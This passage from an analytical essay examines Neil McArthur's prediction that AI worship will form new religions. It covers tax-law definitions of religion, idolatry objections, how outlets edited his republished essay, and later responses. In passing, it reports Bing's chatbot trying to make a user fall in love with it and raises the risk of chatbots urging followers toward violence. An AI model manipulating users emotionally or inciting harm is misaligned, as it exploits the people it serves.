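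McArthur was right about the anguish. The accounts of both episodes describe grief, complaints and campaigning, but no attacks on the designers. The episodes test his warning only indirectly, because most of the people who missed these chatbots loved them or enjoyed their company rather than worshipping them, and a worshipper might react differently. Not every heavy user wanted to keep GPT-4o. A plaintiff named Jacquez told a reporter for Futurism's *Reality Break* that he hoped his lawsuit would force it off the market. A company in OpenAI's position will hurt somebody whether it keeps the model or withdraws it. Replika's makers gave no warning, and a rule requiring notice would at least have spared their users the shock without leaving a harmful model in place.

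### What tax authorities count as a religion

McArthur says that tax authorities come closest to keeping an official registry of religions and that they usually define religion very broadly. As evidence, he cites the IRS, the US tax authority, which he says asks whether an organisation's members sincerely hold their beliefs and whether its practices are illegal or contrary to clearly defined public policy. An IRS training text confirms that officials may examine whether a belief is sincere but not whether it is valid. Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, won its tax exemption under this system.

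But American law also has a narrower category, the "church", which files less paperwork than other religious organisations and has extra protection in audits. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is a "Church" for Federal Tax Purposes?* (2025) lists 14 criteria that the IRS uses as a guide, including a formal code of doctrine, ordained ministers, established places of worship and regular congregations. Some courts require at least a body of believers who regularly assemble to worship. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled against a group whose "virtual congregation" listened to sermons over the internet at set times, because the listeners had no chance to interact with one another. AI worshippers who talked to one another on Discord might do better on that point, but a person praying alone to a chatbot would not.

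Canada, where McArthur works, has a stricter test. The revenue minister refused to register the Church of Atheism of Central Canada as a charity. In *Church of Atheism of Central Canada v. Minister of National Revenue*, Rivoalen (2019) upheld the refusal for a unanimous Federal Court of Appeal. Earlier cases suggested that a religion needs faith in a higher power, worship of that power, and a particular and comprehensive system of faith and worship. Rivoalen accepted that Buddhism shows the first two are not always necessary. The church failed on the third because it offered mainstream science as its doctrine and gave few details of its sacred "Ten Commandments of Energy".

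The Supreme Court of Canada ended *Church of Atheism of Central Canada v. Minister of National Revenue* in 2020 by dismissing the church's request to appeal. The case may be a poor guide to how a better-prepared group would fare. The legal scholars Chan and Kislowicz point out that the church had no lawyer and that the evidence before the court was probably sparse.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales turned down a group inspired by Star Wars, concluding in *The Temple of the Jedi Order* (2016) that Jediism is not a religion in charity law. Its reasons, quoted in Sandberg's *The Farce Awakens* (2016), were that the group existed entirely on the web, that people could adopt Jediism as a lifestyle, and that each member's freedom to develop within "a loose framework" eroded whatever cohesion the doctrine had. Sandberg, a law professor, criticises the decision for assuming that religious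 life can't take place online and that believers must all practise in the same way. New Zealand also refused a Jedi society. Charities Services' *Jedi Society Incorporated* explains that the refusal was based on the requirement that a religion be "sufficiently structured, cogent and serious".

The same Temple of the Jedi Order already had charitable status in the United States, according to *Jediism is Not a Recognized Religion in England and Wales* (Feikert-Ahalt, 2017). McArthur's claim therefore fits the American exemption much better than these other systems. The refusals partly support his view that the law doesn't rank beliefs by content, since most of the objections concerned structure. But he predicts religions that will exist mainly online and have no priests, with doctrines that may change from day to day even for a single believer. Canadian or English officials could refuse such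 a group largely because of these features.

Refusing to register the group would cost it money but would not make its religion illegal. Rivoalen calls registration a privilege and an indirect tax subsidy, and says the atheists could carry on as before without it. Tax rulings are therefore a poor guide to whether a country protects worshippers from persecution, which is the more important part of what McArthur asks for.

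### Idolatry and illusion

Many religious people would object that AI worship is idolatry. In the Methodist Church in Singapore's *On “deifying” AI*, the theologian Roland Chia warns Christians against exchanging a relationship with God for "the comforting echo of an algorithm". He is as worried about chatbots that speak as Jesus as he is about a church that worships AI. AI and Faith gives Kruger's broader definition of idolatry as attributing ultimate value where it doesn't belong. By that standard, a person can make an idol of AI by trusting it too much. Kruger adds that believers who cling to fixed ideas about God and humanity make idols of those ideas.

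McArthur can reply that legal protection doesn't depend on a belief being true. Many faiths regard some others as idolatrous, and a state that acted on such judgments would have to choose among them. This is a reply to anyone who wants the law to discourage AI worship, but not to Chia, who is advising Christians and proposes no ban. McArthur also asks society to "value" the new religions' beliefs as well as tolerate them, but a Christian could defend a neighbour's right to pray to ChatGPT without valuing the prayer.

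A secular critic would say that AI worship rests on an illusion. Singler compares the way people find messages in chatbots to the Barnum effect, the tendency to take a general statement, such as a horoscope, as a description of oneself. McArthur largely agrees. He calls the opening section of his preprint "The Intelligence Illusion", and his concept of apparent consciousness doesn't require the AI to be conscious. He can again say that the law protects sincere belief whether or not it is correct. But the company that runs the chatbot presumably doesn't believe that its product is a god. If it encouraged customers to think so to sell subscriptions, the customers' sincerity should not protect the company from a charge of fraud.

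For believers, McArthur recommends public education about how AI works and what it can and can't do. He expects this to keep the religions from being based on dangerous misinformation, but not to prevent them. Education could correct some factual errors, such as the idea that a chatbot knows everything or has chosen one user out of millions, but it may not change how people interpret the facts. Singler describes Matthew Watkins, who coined the term "LLM theism" and found in 2023 that certain odd words in a prompt made a language model produce uncanny replies. One of the words probably came from the name of a cryptocurrency expert mentioned in the model's training text. Watkins knew this and still took the replies as a sign of something transcendent.

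## Where the essay was republished and how people responded

The Conversation published McArthur's essay on 15 March 2023. Within two weeks a technology news site, a Cypriot newspaper and an American science site had reprinted it, and at least four other outlets also republished it. Editors may have run the essay without agreeing with its call to celebrate AI worship, since The Conversation's articles are free to republish and this one was short, lively and written by a professor.

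The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* allow anyone to reprint an article, online or on paper, under a Creative Commons licence, a standard copyright notice that grants permission in advance. Under the "Attribution/No Derivatives" version that The Conversation uses, the reprint must credit the author, the author's institution and The Conversation, and editors can't change the text except to update references to time and place or to fit their house style. They need the author's approval for larger changes and for translations. They may choose their own pictures and put the article behind a paywall, but they can't sell it separately.

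Online reprints also have to include a page counter, an invisible one-pixel image that lets The Conversation and McArthur see where people are reading the essay. It counts page views but doesn't measure what readers thought of the essay.

### What the editors changed

The technology site Tech Xplore ran the essay on 16 March. Raw Story's *Gods in the machine?* reproduces the whole text under the original headline, and Japan Today also ran it in full. Other editors kept McArthur's argument but changed what readers saw first.

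The original headline says that AI "may" result in new religions, which is milder than the essay, where McArthur calls it inevitable that some users will see AIs as higher beings. Big Think, an American ideas website, kept the "may" and added a subtitle, which appears on its author page, *Neil McArthur*: "Some would say AI is immortal and all-knowing — Godlike, even." McArthur had simply written that AI is immortal, whereas the subtitle attributes the claim to unnamed other people.

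Rationale Magazine republished the essay as *Gods in the machine*, with a headline that mentions "artificial intelligence and new religions" but makes no forecast. The magazine belongs to the Rationalist Society of Australia, which is unlikely to promote a new religion. Its editors removed the subheadings and corrected a small grammatical error. They also chose a pull quote likely to appeal to rationalists, in which McArthur says that AI-based religions will be less hierarchical because nobody can claim special access to divine wisdom.

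The science site EarthSky was the most wary. It published the essay on 26 March as *AI worship could result in future new religions*, with a note that the opinions were the author's alone and not necessarily those of its editors. In the caption under the main picture, it asked whether AI would bring "new forms of idolatry". "Idolatry" implies disapproval, and McArthur doesn't use the word in the essay. EarthSky also credited the prediction to "some experts" in the caption, although the essay had one author.

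For an opposing view, EarthSky sent readers to "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a New York Times article by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues. It came out a week before McArthur's essay and isn't about religion. Chomsky and his colleagues argue that programs like ChatGPT don't reason or use language as people do, and can't think morally. If they are right, McArthur exaggerated when he wrote that AI displays more intelligence than most humans. His prediction could still be right, because it depends on how chatbots seem to their users. Their argument is a bigger problem for his request that society value the new religions' beliefs, since those beliefs might include the idea that a program without moral understanding is a good moral guide.

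The *Cyprus Mail*, by contrast, cut the essay heavily when it republished it as *Gods in the machine* on 23 March 2023. It kept McArthur's call to celebrate AI worship and the sentences in which he opposes suppressing the religions or making companies restrict their chatbots to prevent them. But it dropped the passage just before those sentences, where he calls for careful regulation to stop companies exploiting believers and to stop chatbots telling them to commit violence. It also dropped his warning about exploitation, his argument that most worshippers would be peaceful, and everything he wrote about legal rights and tax.

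The cuts make McArthur look more reckless than he was. In the full essay he accepts one kind of regulation and rejects another, but readers in Cyprus would have seen only the rejection. The newspaper also kept his remark that AI might one day become something like a god in the Singularity, but cut the next sentence, where he says that nobody can predict when or whether this will happen. The Conversation's rules seem to require the author's approval for cuts this large, and McArthur may have given it. In the credit line, the newspaper says only that the article is republished under a Creative Commons licence, so readers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

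### The Daily Telegraph interview

The Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, published its own article on 18 March 2023, with quotes from McArthur that are not in the essay. He told the paper that no organised AI religion existed yet, and that the activity so far was on forums such as Reddit. The Telegraph nevertheless stated that online sects were emerging.

These two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a few people posting on the same forum count as a sect. McArthur's is better supported, because he had found little on Reddit himself. It was also accurate at the time, because Levandowski had closed his church and had not yet revived it.

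In the interview, McArthur said there were no organised AI religions as of March 2023. Unfortunately, the essay does not say this, so a reader told that the world is "about to witness the birth" of a religion could easily suppose he had already found some early congregations. The interview makes his prediction easier to test by giving it a starting point. A scattering of forum posts would not be enough to prove him right, since he already knew of some.

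### The prediction without the welcome

Writers who summarised the essay tended to keep its prediction and leave out its argument for welcoming AI worship. The clearest example is *Artificial Intelligence May Result in a New Religion*, a sermon illustration (a short item for preachers to use in a sermon) from the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today. The magazine introduces the passage as McArthur's words, and most of them are, but it shortened the text without marking the cuts. It changed his "or perhaps even months" to "or even months", which makes him sound a little more certain.

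The sermon illustration includes McArthur's prediction, the five godlike traits and Bing's attempt to make a user fall in love with it. It ends with the danger that chatbots might ask their followers to do something destructive, or that followers might think they had. In the essay, this danger comes well before the end, and McArthur then argues that society should celebrate AI worship anyway. The illustration is followed instead by a suggested "preaching angle" on false religion and idols, with a reminder that people have been turning away from the true God since the Garden of Eden.

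Christianity Today doesn't dispute McArthur's prediction, since a preacher who wants to warn against AI worship can use an expert's claim that it is inevitable. But a preacher who relied on this sermon illustration could quote McArthur as a fellow critic of AI worship without knowing that he had asked people to celebrate it. The magazine has no duty to promote a view that it presumably rejects, and a sermon illustration has to be short, but one more sentence would have been enough to mention his view.

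*A New Religion from AI*, a 2026 feature in the online magazine Huxley.media, also leaves out that McArthur welcomes religions that worship AI. It names him once, for the view that AI could lead to new religions, then turns to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks AI could attract followers with sacred texts of its own. The feature goes on to repeat much of McArthur's reasoning without naming him. It says some users will inevitably see AI as a higher being, compares this with religions based on extraterrestrials, and lists nearly the same godlike traits as he does. A reader would probably credit these points to Harari or the magazine.

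Huxley.media's feature also exaggerates the Bing story. McArthur wrote that the chatbot tried to make one user fall in love with it. In Huxley.media's version, it tried this with "users" and also asked for devotion. The feature does include a named person who preaches that AI is God, which McArthur didn't have in 2023. Artie Fishel, a former musician, promotes Robotheism in videos, wearing a white wig and an "AI is God" T-shirt. His costume makes it hard to judge how serious he is, and his preaching doesn't show that he has a congregation.

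### McArthur's restatement in 2024

McArthur discussed the subject again in September 2024 on his university's podcast, in an episode listed as *AI and the Future of Humanity*, with "Work, Worship, and Relationships" in the subtitle. The discussion of worship lasted only a few minutes. The host, university president Michael Benarroch, said the idea sounded like science fiction and asked how society should respond to it.

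McArthur began by telling the University of Manitoba podcast that every religion he could think of had at least one chatbot to answer questions about it, and that religious leaders were using AI to help write their sermons. He mentioned that Text with Jesus includes Satan, but only for paying customers. In all these examples, AI serves existing religions. He gave no example of the new churches he was still speculating about, although Levandowski had announced the return of his own church ten months earlier.

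In the essay, McArthur lists five traits to explain the attraction. In the podcast, he emphasised that AI seems to know everything, speaks to each person directly about their own problems, and is "truly a mystery". The last point was new. He said that people call God a mystery, and that even the engineers who build these systems don't know exactly how they work or foresee everything they can do.

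This is close to Keane and Tewari's explanation of why people trust oracles. It also complicates the remedy McArthur proposed in his preprint, which was to teach the public how AI works. A teacher can explain that a language model predicts words, but an honest teacher would have to add that nobody fully understands how it produces a particular answer, and a believer might find that encouraging. The comparison with God is loose, however. When theologians say God is beyond human understanding, they usually mean in principle, whereas researchers are studying how these models work internally and expect to understand them better. McArthur's new reason for awe could therefore weaken with time.

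Elsewhere in the interview he was unimpressed by AI, saying that it couldn't innovate, was really bad at mathematics, wrote "very average, boring scripts" and could get a B-plus in a second-year humanities exam. This is an odd description of something whose creativity he had compared with a god's. He could answer that the comparison described how AI appears to people inclined to worship it, and in the podcast he did say that it was "apparently" infinitely knowledgeable. The remark about mathematics soon went out of date as the models improved, which if anything helps his case.

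He said that society should be "quite accepting" of AI-based religions. He had gone further in the essay, where he wanted people to celebrate AI worship and value its beliefs. He conceded that an AI-based religion could become violent, but pointed out that existing religions can be violent too and that society generally accepts them. He added that technology is one reason people lose their traditional faith, so it makes sense that they would look for a new one in technology. That doesn't follow, because people don't necessarily look for a new faith in whatever led them to lose the old one.

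Benarroch asked whether it was possible to program the violence out of religion. McArthur replied that companies could add safeguards, but some would always sell chatbots without them. He also said that users dislike heavily restricted chatbots because they want something more spontaneous and unpredictable. That preference gives companies a commercial reason not to restrict their chatbots heavily, which supports his earlier call for regulation more than it supports trusting the companies.

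### Replies to McArthur

Few people seem to have answered McArthur by name. Many theologians have written about AI and idolatry, but his essay did not prompt most of that writing.

Readers of Japan Today left 15 comments under its reprint, and the discussion soon moved off topic. One reader said "No thanks!" and another didn't believe in any gods. A third joked that millions of people already bow their heads all day to the device in their hands. Several comments were about the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain Banks, which depict a society looked after by vastly intelligent machines called Minds.

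Two of the comments bear on the essay. A reader called albaleo noted that Banks's Minds care for people without demanding worship, and that an AI that suggests what to eat is very different from one that also provides the food for free. This is a fair criticism of McArthur's list of godlike traits, which includes guidance in daily life but leaves out providing for people. Another reader, dagon, wanted to abolish tax exemptions for all religions. This would technically meet McArthur's request that the authorities treat AI-based religions like older ones, though McArthur was hoping for more generous treatment.

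The most substantial reply is William Clocksin's *Religion and the Android* (2024), published in Zygon, a journal of religion and science. Clocksin, a retired computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, groups McArthur's prediction with other ideas that circulate mainly in the popular media. He calls them part of a "techno-gnostic vision" that mixes AI research with science fiction and ends either in idolatry or in the hubris of thinking that technology can fix everything. He repeats most of the godlike traits McArthur attributes to AI and objects that McArthur does not critique such a deity, which is very different from the "loving, abiding, and incarnational" God of Christianity.

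Clocksin doesn't develop the objection. McArthur treats freedom from pain and hunger as a mark of divinity, but Christians believe that God became a man who went hungry and died in pain, and many worship him partly for that reason. It is also hard to call a chatbot "abiding" when its owner can retire it.

This objection doesn't undermine McArthur's prediction, because he is describing what might lead people to worship an AI, and people can worship something that doesn't deserve it. The objection has more force against his claim that society should value the new religions' beliefs, because then it matters whether the god is worth admiring. Clocksin doesn't mention that claim. Like Christianity Today, he presents McArthur only as someone who predicts AI worship, so he applies his best objection to the prediction instead.

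The rest of Clocksin's article is about robots that might one day become religious themselves, but it contains an idea that McArthur could use. Clocksin thinks that people have a basic capacity to see others as persons, even when the others are imaginary or not human. People use this capacity when something takes the role a human would normally have in an interaction. He uses it to explain why chatbot users feel that they are talking to someone and how believers form personal relationships with supernatural beings. If he is right, talking to a chatbot and praying draw on the same ability, so moving from one to the other would be less strange than it sounds. This would not explain why anyone would take a chatbot for a god, since people also see their pets as persons without worshipping them.
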